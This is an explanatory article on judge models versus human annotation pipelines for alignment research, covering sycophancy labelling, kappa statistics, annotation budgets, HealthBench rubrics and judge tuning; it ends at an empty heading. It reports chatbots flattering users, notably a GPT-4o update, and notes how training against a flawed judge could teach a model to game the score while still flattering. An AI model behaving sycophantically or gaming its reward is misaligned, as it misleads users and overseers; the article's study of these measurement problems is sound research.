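# Judge models versus human annotation pipelines for alignment research

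## What are judge models and human annotation pipelines?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it consists of judging whether a model's outputs or actions were honest, harmful or useful. Software can check a sum or test code, but there is no answer key for whether a reply misled its reader, so a person or another model has to read the reply and record a judgement. A recorded judgement about one output, or one pair of outputs, is called a label. Researchers need thousands of labels, both to measure how often a model misbehaves and to train it not to.

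A human annotation pipeline is the process researchers use to collect labels from people, including guidelines, recruitment, training, software, checking and pay. Researchers can instead use a judge model (or judge), a language model prompted or trained to score or compare the outputs of AI models. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), treats the basic judge as a function that takes an output and some fixed context, such as a rubric (a written list of criteria), and returns a verdict. The survey still takes human judgement as the reference standard, but people are slow and expensive and often disagree, whereas a judge can quickly apply the same instructions to any number of outputs.

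### Labelling 5,000 replies by hand

Suppose a team wants to label each of 5,000 chatbot replies as sycophantic or not, where sycophancy means excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. If a user has stated a false belief, the team can check the reply against the facts, but requests for advice rarely allow this. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks whether it was wrong to leave bags of rubbish on a branch in a park without bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that the user was not at fault and praised the intention to clean up, while a human commenter replied that visitors should take their rubbish home. To cover such cases, the paper uses a definition from sociology, which counts a reply as sycophantic when it goes too far in protecting the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others.

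The team first turns a definition like that into guidelines that a stranger could apply, deciding, for example, whether "great question" counts, or sympathy for someone whose dog has died. Then the team recruits annotators, trains them and gives them a small pilot batch. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend working in batches throughout. The team measures quality after each batch, and if the labels are poor, it retrains the annotators, rewrites the guidelines or sends the batch back. Cheng and colleagues' three annotators reached high agreement after a pilot round and a discussion of the cases they had labeled differently.

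Double labelling means that at least two annotators label the same reply without seeing each other's answers. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators did this for 48 interactions, identifying their evidence and writing a short rationale for each one. On average, two of them gave the same final classification in 86.1% of cases. At that rate, a team that double-labelled all 5,000 replies would have about 700 disagreements to settle. This step, called adjudication, requires either a majority vote, which needs a third annotator, or a decision by someone more experienced. The team can also mix in control questions with known answers, or ask experts to reread a sample and estimate the error rate.

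Few projects do all of this. Klie and colleagues collected 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation, and judged 30% of the efforts they assessed to be subpar. The publications rarely mentioned pilot studies or annotator training, though some authors may have done these without reporting them. Klie and colleagues also gathered estimates of the share of wrong labels in well-known datasets, which were 23.9% for TACRED, a dataset about relations between named things, and up to 30% for GoEmotions, a dataset about emotions in text. Labelling emotions is more like labelling flattery than most labelling tasks are, so a team should not assume that its labels are correct just because people made them.

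### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The usual test of labels is agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same label. Agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Researchers use reference labels, which are trusted labels that usually come from people, to check or correct a judge. Suppose the reference labels mark 500 of the 5,000 replies as flattering the user. A judge that marks every reply "not flattering" agrees with the reference labels on 4,500 replies, or 90%, but misses all 500 flattering replies.

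Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the standard formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept the same label frequencies but assigned labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge that flags nothing, "not flattering" makes up 90% of the reference labels and 100% of the verdicts, so p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and kappa is 0. If half of the replies flattered the user and the judge flagged half, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

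The table compares three invented judges on the 5,000 replies, of which 10% truly flatter.

| Judge | Correct flags | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Flags 500 replies | 250 | 90% | 0.44 | 10% |
| Flags 900 replies | 500 | 92% | 0.67 | 18% |

The judge that flags 900 replies has the best agreement and kappa, even though it nearly doubles the apparent rate of flattery. Kappa does not distinguish false positives from false negatives.

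Raw agreement and kappa also differ in real evaluations. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers of models' written reasoning. They agreed 82.3% of the time on one type of case, with a kappa of 0.35, and 80.8% of the time on another, with a kappa of 0.42, so the higher agreement went with the lower kappa. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and criticize the field for still using raw agreement as its headline figure. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared in pairs, they put the kappa corresponding to "85% agreement" at about 0.48. Part of that gap may be due to ties rather than chance agreement, because their agreement figure excludes ties and their kappa apparently does not.

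Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when one label is rare. Two annotators who each flag 50 of the 5,000 replies, 25 of them in common, agree on 99% of cases but get a kappa of about 0.5. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because one label dominates its validation sets, and instead reports raw agreement and two alternative coefficients. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both raw agreement and kappa because lopsided labels are common in safety evaluation. Reporting both seems better, provided that the paper also reports how often each label occurs.

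### Labelling the same replies with a judge

A team that uses a judge also starts from a definition, but writes it into a prompt. Cheng and colleagues began with definitions from the literature and added examples of what did and did not count as needed. In their prompt for judging whether advice accepts the user's framing of a problem, they specified that words such as "but" and "however" are not enough to count as a challenge, and that the answer should be a single digit. The team also has to choose a format. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes scoring one output at a time, comparing two, and ranking a list. These formats can give contradictory results. A judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, but still prefer the second in a direct comparison. A yes-or-no judgment on each reply is enough for flattery.

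Researchers also have to choose which model to use as the judge. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at the time, and its owner often offers it only as an online service. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, so people with the right hardware can run it themselves and keep it unchanged. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs as a service. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, used the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

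Before relying on the judge, the team checks it against reference labels. In the study with Llama, an expert labelled 320 responses using the same codebook that went into the judge's prompt, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of them. On the outcome of the disputed claim, agreement between the judge and the expert was modest, with a kappa of 0.52, but the two experts agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.54.

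A judge model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives the arithmetic for yes-or-no labels. If a judge is right 93% of the time, a person is right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, the two agree in about 79% of cases (0.93 × 0.84 + 0.07 × 0.16). Two such people agree in about 73%. Agreement with a single annotator therefore understates a good judge's accuracy, which is one reason to build reference labels from several people's votes.

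If the check goes well, the judge labels all 5,000 replies. But the judge can agree less with human annotators when another team reuses the prompt on different data. Cheng and colleagues checked their GPT-4o judge on 150 replies for each form of sycophancy. For the three forms relevant here (emotional validation, indirect language and accepting the user's framing), it matched the annotators' majority in 83–88% of cases, with kappas of 0.65 to 0.70. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the same judge and rubrics on newer chatbots and on posts whose writers an online community had already found at fault. Against their two annotators, agreement fell to 59–70% and kappa to 0.19–0.34. The judge marked 53% of the replies as accepting the user's framing, while the annotators marked 31% and 36%. Annotator noise does not explain all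 of the disagreement, because kappa stayed below 0.4 even on replies where both annotators agreed.

A borrowed judge prompt can also remain accurate on new replies. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reused another of Cheng and colleagues' prompts, on whether a reply implies that the user did wrong, and rechecked it on 300 responses. The judge agreed with the human majority on 81.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.63, close to the original 83% and 0.67. A team cannot know in advance whether a borrowed prompt will remain accurate, so each new set of replies needs its own reference labels.

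Some teams combine judge models with human annotation. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two judge models labelled the replies of AI tutors, and the authors settled the 530 cases on which the judges disagreed, finding sycophancy in 520 of them. The authors also reread 100 cases on which the judges had agreed and changed 10 from a pass to sycophancy, which they would have missed if they had reviewed only the disagreements.

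### Measuring a model and training one

The team may want its 5,000 labels so that it can report what share of the chatbot's replies flatter. The main concern is then judge bias, the systematic difference between a judge's average score for a model and the score that reference labels would give. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces this bias to a judge's two error rates and gives the example of a judge that misses 10% of positive cases and wrongly flags 30% of negative ones. For a chatbot that flatters in 10% of replies, that judge would report 0.9 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 36%. For a chatbot that flatters in 20%, it would report 42%. The judge still ranks the two chatbots correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from ten points to six. If the judge wrongly flagged only 20% of the second chatbot's non-flattering replies, perhaps because of a plainer style, it would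 report 34%, and the second chatbot would appear to flatter less than the first. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can produce a false winner.

A respectable kappa does not rule this out. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a sycophancy benchmark, had four annotators check a correctness judge on 48 responses. On the complete responses, the judge's agreement with the annotators' majority had a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.63 between pairs of annotators. When the judge disagreed with the majority, it almost always marked an answer incorrect that the majority had marked correct. Researchers can estimate such errors from a sample of human labels and subtract them. The sample efficiency factor measures how many times more reference labels they would need for the same precision without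 the judge.

Training uses labels differently. An annotator or a judge reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one, which produces a preference pair. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs, so that it gives any response a numerical score r. The usual assumption is that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

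P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses the same loop but replaces some or all of the human preferences with a judge's. One example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, in which a model compares responses against written principles.

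An error in measurement only gives the team a wrong number, but an error in training changes the chatbot. The invented judge that flags 500 replies, half of them wrongly, gives exactly the right share of flattery, but training on its labels would penalise 250 replies that aren't flattering and let through 250 that are. If those mistakes are random, they mostly slow the learning down, but mistakes with a pattern are worse. Cheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes marked advice as emotionally validating merely because it contained the word "empathetic". Training against that judge could teach a chatbot to avoid the word and keep flattering. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising a judge's or reward model's score after the quality the score is meant to measure has stopped rising.

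OpenAI had both problems with human labels in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Tests before release looked good, since none of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets also reward sycophantic responses, so human labels don't protect against a fault that people enjoy.

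### Prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and reward models

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model with instructions. A team can switch it from judging flattery to judging dishonesty by rewriting the prompt and checking the judge again. A fine-tuned judge is a model that developers have trained further on examples of judgements from people or a stronger model. The developers need those examples, and the computing power to train on them, before the judge can give verdicts, but they can then use a smaller model and keep it unchanged.

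A reward model also comes from further training, but it returns only a number, which means little except in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. A prompted or fine-tuned judge can return a label, often with an explanation, that a person can read and dispute. Their uses still overlap, since developers can use a judge's verdicts directly in reinforcement learning and a reward model's scores to compare chatbots.

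Most of the cost of developing a judge comes before its first real use. Amortisation means spreading this one-off cost over all the judge's uses. If a team uses the judge to label only one batch of 5,000 replies, the whole development cost counts toward that batch.

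## What does human annotation cost, and what does it buy?

Human labels have a set-up cost and a cost per label. Set-up covers writing the guidelines, preparing the software, recruiting annotators, obtaining ethics approval and running pilot rounds, and it comes to much the same sum for 500 replies as for 50,000. The cost per label depends on hourly pay, the minutes each item takes, the number of people who label each item, and the share of the work that the team pays for and then rejects. In symbols:

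C = S + N × k × (t / 60) × w × (1 + f) / u

Here S is the set-up cost, N the number of items, k the labels per item, t the minutes per label, w the hourly pay, f the platform's fee as a share of pay, and u the share of labels the team keeps.

Rejecting poor work can more than double the price of annotation. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid crowd workers $40.98 per 100 examples to classify uses of the word "they" in Reddit comments, then discarded the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students with good results in linguistics cost $68.75. The filter was strict. It removed everyone who did worse than chance on the examples that needed context, then the lower half of the rest. Most projects should therefore lose less.

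Claimed qualifications may also be poor predictors of accuracy. Workers who listed English language as a skill got 68.5% of Hartmann's examples right, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. The students got 80.8%, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Pay in 2026

Most people who rate AI outputs earn ordinary wages. The Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from Dagens PS, gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers and $12–25 for simple tasks. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert contractors, compiled those figures from job sites. Its adverts offer lawyers $60–150 an hour and doctors $110–250. The *Wall Street Journal*, in an article carried by Mint, reports up to $250 for dermatologists, $150 for poets and $45 for a video editor.

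*The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, has the best figures on pay for scientists. It covers adverts from 7 November to 4 December 2026 and gives a median of $90 an hour for maths and science roles open to US residents. The median is also $90 for safety work and red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model), but company medians range from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. For law, medicine and finance combined, Surge AI advertises a median of $300 and Volga Partners $24.

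Annotators can earn far less than advertised. Dagens PS cites a company that offered Swedish-speaking annotators €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn reported earning as little as €3.

### A crowd budget and an expert budget

Suppose the team in the sycophancy example pays crowd workers to label its 5,000 replies. A second team wants doctors to judge 5,000 replies to medical questions.

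Recent studies give a rough guide to crowd pay and speed. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid $12 an hour, the recommended rate on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) paid $16 an hour. Its workers took 11.2 minutes on a task that seems to have covered about a dozen pieces of legal evidence, or just under a minute each. Hartmann's participants took about 75 seconds per example. Chatbot replies are often longer than a Reddit comment, so the table allows 90 seconds.

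The other figures are assumptions. Both platforms charge a fee equal to a third of pay. The crowd team needs 110 researcher hours for set-up, at $50 an hour, and $500 for pilot labels. The medical team needs 200 researcher hours and 50 doctor hours.

| | Crowd workers | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per reply | 3 | 2, plus a third for one reply in five |
| Total labels | 15,000 | 11,000 |
| Minutes per label | 1.5 | 5 |
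| Hours of work | 375 | 917 |
| Hourly pay | $16 | $150 |
| Pay plus platform fee | $8,000 | $183,000 |
| Share of work rejected | 20% | 5% |
| Cost after rejected work | $10,000 | $193,000 |
| Set-up | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $16,000 | $213,000 |
| Cost per reply | $3.20 | $43 |

Set-up is 38% of the crowd budget, so small crowd projects cost more per reply, with the price rising to $14 each at 500 replies. If the crowd team rejected as much work as Hartmann did, its total would rise to about $24,000. The doctors' budget depends mostly on how long each label takes, and savings on software or recruitment would make little difference. If each label took ten minutes instead of five, the total would be about $406,000.

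### What laboratories spend, and the shortage of experts

News reports on the annotation market give suppliers' income rather than any one laboratory's budget. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports an analyst's estimate that the industry of experts who grade and correct models for AI laboratories is worth at least $17 billion. Surge AI, which supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has passed $1 billion in revenue, according to Dagens PS.

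The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. bianet reports that the company's gross revenue had reached an annual rate of roughly $2 billion by June 2026. These figures suggest that clients pay up to 37% on top of what contractors receive, close to the one-third fee in the table.

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, says demand for experts is three to four times what his company can supply, but he has a commercial interest in saying so, and many people want the work. According to bianet, Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants. A contractor at a similar company told the site that she went from 20 hours a week to three hours in her final two weeks, after the project's workforce had tripled. The shortage seems to be limited to particular specialists at particular times,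 and a small research team that needs twenty toxicologists for a month would have to outbid the laboratories for them.

### From ratings to rubrics

Developers used to buy mainly ratings of single replies or pairs. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed unreliable. Programming was an exception because software could test whether the code ran, so a model could learn by trial and error. Financial analysis and advertising have no such test, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work. One contractor in the report spent several hours on each task, writing a question, an ideal answer and a list of criteria.

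A rating applies to one reply, but a model can apply a rubric to any number of replies to the same question. In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), physicians wrote the rubrics and a model applies them. The benchmark consists of 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?* A reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The 3,474 answers they graded had a median of 12 criteria each, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

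The grader is a judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the scoring rule:

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points and a negative criterion worth −8 for making a dangerous recommendation. A reply that meets the first two positive criteria but also makes the dangerous recommendation scores (7 + 5 − 8) / 15, or 27%. A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

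This makes the judge's task easier. A physician has already decided what good advice about a cough would contain, so GPT-4.1 only has to check whether the reply contains it.

Rubrics cost more than direct labels at first. If a doctor took an hour to write the criteria for one conversation, 5,000 rubrics would cost $1 million, including the platform fee, at $150 an hour. One round of direct labels by doctors costs $193,000 in the table, so rubrics would be cheaper from the sixth model tested, not counting the cost of the grader.

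### How OpenAI checked the grader

OpenAI asked physicians to decide the same questions as the grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the resulting data. 186 of the physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

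OpenAI measured the grader by macro-F1. An F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that are correct with the share of truly met criteria that it marks as "met". Macro-F1 averages that score with the F1 score for "not met", so a grader cannot do well by always choosing the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 random examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 when they scored physicians against one another.

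The check covered only 34 criteria that OpenAI applied across many conversations, whereas most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation. The grader may do better on those, since many are more specific, but the check did not test them.

It also assumes that the criteria are correct. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench weights each point without a stated reason or a formal link to medical evidence. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) tested the link to evidence on HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark for clinicians' conversations. Using a language model with manual checks, it found that clinical guidelines supported 881 of 985 clinical criteria (89%) and contradicted 28. Physicians' criteria therefore look mostly sound, though a few wrong ones would penalise every model that gave the right advice.

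A rubric can also become wrong when researchers use it in another country. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, where emergency numbers, medicines and guidelines differ. A language model drafted the changes and specialists reviewed them, rewriting only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Among the criteria whose text changed, the grader's verdict differed from its verdict under plain machine translation in 17.7% of cases, compared with 7.3% when it graded the same criteria again. The ranking of models barely changed, so a team could have skipped the adaptation if it only wanted to know which model was best, but would have needed it to know whether a particular answer was safe in Japan.

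### Are human labels the standard of truth?

Checking a judge model against human annotations assumes that the annotations are right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what crowd workers reward when they give a text a single score. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusal to answer. The study produced 4,440 annotations of 900 texts, including quality checks.

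A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material had much smaller effects, although these errors matter more in most uses. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the result does not show that people ignore harm.

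Carelessness does not explain this. The study mixed in some texts that answered a different prompt, and workers rated these lower over 97% of the time. But the workers also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, and there was no reason the texts would be. A bad first impression seems to have affected labels that should have been independent of it, and an attention check cannot detect that.

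In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues secretly instructed the models to sound assertive or cautious, and to use complex or simple language. They collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 texts, and labelled 300 examples for each kind of error themselves as a standard for comparison. Crowd workers generally missed factual errors, and missed more when the text was assertive. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68.

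Some of that correlation may be justified, since better answers can deserve more confidence, and the researchers' own labels are not a neutral standard. The missed errors are harder to explain away. A judge model trained on the annotators' labels would learn to trust confident mistakes, and would then agree well with annotators who made the same error. The paper also reports that Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than a rival model at the same rated quality. It calls this finding preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways. It suggests using trained and better-motivated annotators as a partial remedy, which would raise the cost per label.

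### Working conditions and annotators' use of AI

Annotators under time pressure have more reason to take shortcuts. The contractor who spoke to bianet said that the client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, while the rubrics kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions. In April 2026 Scale AI, another supplier, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* cites surveys in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills and 22% had experienced homelessness. None of this measures label quality directly, but annotators who lose pay when they take time to check facts will probably check fewer of them.

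Annotators can also ask a chatbot to do the work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests newer researchers miss some cases. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions.

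These figures cover written answers, and people may use models less when they only have to tick a box. But model use would be harder to detect in labels, because the usual signs in the survey were machine-like prose and suspiciously fast work, and only speed would help with labels. Expert pay does not remove the temptation. A Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the article carried by Mint, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, and that it requires time-tracking software partly for this reason.

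For a team developing a judge, reference labels that come from a chatbot are worse than ordinary noise. The judge may agree with them because the two models make similar mistakes, and comparing it with those labels will then make it look better than it is.

### Disagreement as information

Adjudication by majority vote discards the minority labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) supports a more elaborate form of adjudication, which estimates each annotator's reliability and infers one true label from the conflicting ones. The paper reports better results than standard training methods. The approach makes sense if disagreement comes mainly from careless or poorly informed annotators.

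Disagreement between physicians in HealthBench mostly does not come from differences between individual physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that these differences explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and that removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Ambiguous conversations could have been fixed, but this would have helped only a little, because ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

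Annotators' mistakes can also expose a fault in the guidelines. Hartmann's instructions classed words such as "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many participants treated them as generic, and their answers led Hartmann to revise the categories. The language models tended to follow the instructions as written, so they scored higher but did not expose the fault.

Some disagreement between annotators is still error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that treating all opinions as equally valid does not justify keeping every label, because every dataset contains some noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) favours preserving variation, but accepts that researchers cannot yet reliably tell it from sloppiness, even when annotators explain their choices. It makes sense to store every annotator's label alongside the majority label, since the team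 has already paid for the individual labels and can then decide case by case how to treat disagreement.

A team that discards this variation may not be able to recover it from a judge. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict where people will disagree. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did worse at this, although the same training has improved performance on many other tasks.

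## What does it cost to build and run a judge?

A judge for short replies costs several thousand dollars to develop and about a cent per verdict to run. Most of the development money pays for people, who write the guidelines, label the examples that test the judge, and compare prompts and models. In symbols:

C = D + N × c + m × U

Here D is the development cost, N the number of items, c the cost of judging one item, m the number of times the underlying model changes, and U the cost of rechecking the judge after each change.

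The table applies this to the 5,000 replies in the sycophancy example, using the earlier rates of $50 an hour for researchers and $2 per reply for three crowd labels, not counting set-up. The hours and the 1.25 cents per verdict are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, recruitment and pilot | Same as for the crowd project | $6,000 |
| Reference labels | 648 replies at $2 | $1,300 |
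| Search for a prompt and model | 40 researcher hours and 10,000 test verdicts | $2,100 |
| Judging 5,000 replies | One verdict each at 1.25 cents | $63 |
| Each new check after a model change | 10 researcher hours and 200 new reference labels | $900 |

The first four items come to about $9,500, and the verdicts on the 5,000 replies make up less than 1% of that. Judging 50,000 replies would add about $560.

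### Reference labels for tuning and checking

A team uses some reference labels to improve the judge's prompt and keeps others back to test whether the improvement is real. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) did both in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They tested whether language models report facts less faithfully when the facts contradict what the models learned in training. Nine models turned short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. Some lists were true, some had real names or dates swapped in, and some contained invented ones. This produced 102,492 outputs, too many to read, so the team developed a judge to score each one from 1 to 5 for faithfulness.

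Most outputs in a random sample would have had perfect scores, so the researchers ran a first version of the judge and used its scores to pick 540 outputs that varied in quality, language, model size and type of fact. They labelled these outputs themselves with the judge's scores hidden, extended the guidelines whenever an example was unclear, and then went over all the labels again. They rewrote the judge's prompt until its scores came closer to theirs. After fixing the prompt, they labelled another 108 outputs. If each of the 648 labels took three minutes on each of two passes, the work would take 65 hours, or about $3,200 of researcher time.

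Five judges received the final prompt. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so 5 against 1 counts sixteen times as much as 5 against 4.

| Judge | Kappa on 540 tuning labels | Kappa on 108 held-out labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
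| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The researchers had tuned the prompt with DeepSeek's model, the only one whose kappa fell sharply on the new examples. They suspect that their changes overfit, fixing particular mistakes in the 540 examples without making the judge better in general. With only 108 new examples, some of the change in kappa may be due to chance, but without them the team would have had much less reason to distrust that judge.

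Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the authors, but they rejected it as too expensive to run on all the outputs. They chose Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, as the best balance of agreement and price.

### Searching over prompts and models

Kochelka and colleagues compared five judges with one prompt. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) compared 4,480 judges, each of which picked the better of two chatbot answers.

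They built 80 prompts from five output formats and four yes-or-no choices: whether to show the judge an example, ask for its own answer first, ask for an explanation, and require JSON, a structured text format. They combined these prompts with seven open-weight models, four temperatures (which control how random a model's output is), and two ways of judging each pair, in one order or in both. That gives 80 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 4,480 judge configurations.

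Testing every judge on all 3,548 tuning comparisons would have taken 15.9 million verdicts. The researchers used successive elimination instead:

1. Run all 4,480 judges on 400 comparisons.
2. Run the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons.
3. Run the best 400 on all 3,548 comparisons.

This took 4.65 million verdicts. Each takes 0.6 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor that rents for $2.79 an hour, so the total cost is about $2,160.

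At each step, the researchers ranked the judges by both price and agreement with people. A judge went into the top group if no other judge was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. They then set that group aside, applied the same rule to the remaining judges, and repeated. A cheap judge could therefore survive alongside a more accurate but more expensive one.

The paper estimates that testing the same number of judges by the methods of AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that use a judge to rank chatbots, would have cost $2.2 million, about a thousand times what its own search cost. Each judge would have had to assess the answers of 20 chatbots, at about $25 per chatbot. Most of the saving comes from cheaper verdicts. Compared with Arena-Hard, the cost per verdict falls by a factor of about 108, from 5 cents to 0.05 cents, because the search runs open-weight models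 on rented hardware instead of paying for GPT-4. The number of verdicts needed to test one judge also falls by a factor of 2.8. Elimination reduces the cost by a further factor of 3.4, and without it the search would have cost about $7,400.

Salinas and colleagues used fewer verdicts per judge because they changed what they measured. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test whether a judge ranks chatbots in the same order as people. With 6,500 verdicts, that test could not distinguish a 32-billion-parameter judge from a 72-billion-parameter one, but measuring agreement with people on individual comparisons could.

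The $2,160 also leaves out the cost of the human labels, which were existing votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The search and the final test used 6,548 of these votes. At the crowd rate of about 67 cents a label, they would cost about $4,400, twice the price of the computing.

On 3,000 held-out comparisons, the best large tuned judge agreed with the human votes 49% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts, including a tie, scores 33%, and always choosing the longer answer scores 42%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with Arena-Hard's prompt scored 50% but cost $1.20 per thousand verdicts, compared with $0.48 for the tuned judge. On this test, the search therefore lowered the running cost but did not improve agreement.

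A team with a smaller budget can reuse the search's findings. The choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the output format. Asking for a score out of 10 for each answer worked best, and judging each pair in both orders helped, though it doubles the number of verdicts. Asking for an explanation lowered agreement, but according to the paper, that result may not hold for newer models that reason at length before answering. A few dozen well-chosen configurations are probably enough for most projects. The team should still test the winner on fresh labels, because when many judges are compared on a small sample, the top score is partly due to luck. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of an agreement rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points.

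### Fine-tuning a judge

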